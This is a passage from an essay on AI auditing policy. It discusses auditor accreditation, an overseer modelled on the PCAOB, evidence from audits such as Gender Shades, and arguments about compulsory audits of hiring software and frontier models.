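Accreditation means that an outside body checks an auditor's competence and independence and can withdraw its approval. California's new laws are a first step towards accreditation. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several grades of certificate, with separate endorsements for specialities. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most lenient auditor.

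A certificate shows that an auditor was once judged competent, but someone still has to check the auditor's later work. In 2002, in response to the collapse of the energy company Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board, a nonprofit corporation, registers these auditors, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its standards, and fees on listed companies and brokers pay most of its costs. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body for AI.

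The board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits its staff inspected in 2023. The staff concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these auditors make serious mistakes even though their profession has a long history, detailed rules and a powerful overseer, and AI auditors have none of these advantages yet.

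An overseer would still be more useful than accreditation alone. Its inspectors could have found the random scores in the New York audit even without agreement on how much bias is acceptable. They could also check whether a frontier auditor had tested the version that customers use. Judging whether the auditor drew the right conclusion about a model's dangers would be harder, and the inspectors would have to come from the same small pool of experts as the auditors.

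### Which audits lead to change

Some audits have worked without legal power behind them. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed people's gender from photographs. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

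The follow-up audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Their products were wrong about 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. The comparison suggests that public criticism spurred the companies named in the first audit to act, although they may have been working on improvements already. The first audit named products that anyone could buy and test, and the companies could fix the fault without abandoning the product. A CV screener is harder to expose this way because its provider sells it only to employers.

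*AI Auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audit work by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some of it led to the accountability the auditors wanted. The results depended on an audit's design and the institutions around it, as well as its technical method. An accurate measurement may have no effect if it doesn't reach anyone who can use it.

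In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) draw on finance, environmental protection and health care to conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies to account, and that much depends on how the law provides for outsiders to take part. New York's experience fits that conclusion. The city required an audit but did not require employers to correct the problems the audit found, and for two years hardly anyone checked the results.

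### The case against compulsory audits

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. The most basic audit would cost at most 0.12% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins, by the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*. But for a small employer that hires ten people a year, an annual audit of its hiring software could cost more than the software. It would make more sense for the provider to pay for one thorough audit and for employers to add a cheaper check on how they use the software.

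False assurance is a more serious danger. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that relied entirely on test data and showed every result in green, marked "clear". Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. A buyer who trusts such a statement may look less carefully than one who has no audit. Laws could reduce this risk by requiring every audit summary to state what the auditor did not test.

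Some critics doubt that auditors know enough yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Some supporters of auditing also stand to benefit from it, since *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that carry out outside assessments.

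These are good reasons not to require auditors to certify that a frontier model is safe, but they are much weaker as objections to narrower audits. An auditor can already establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it published the unfavourable results, and whether the model it tested is the one on sale. Illinois could begin with questions like these in 2028 and add harder ones as audit methods improve.
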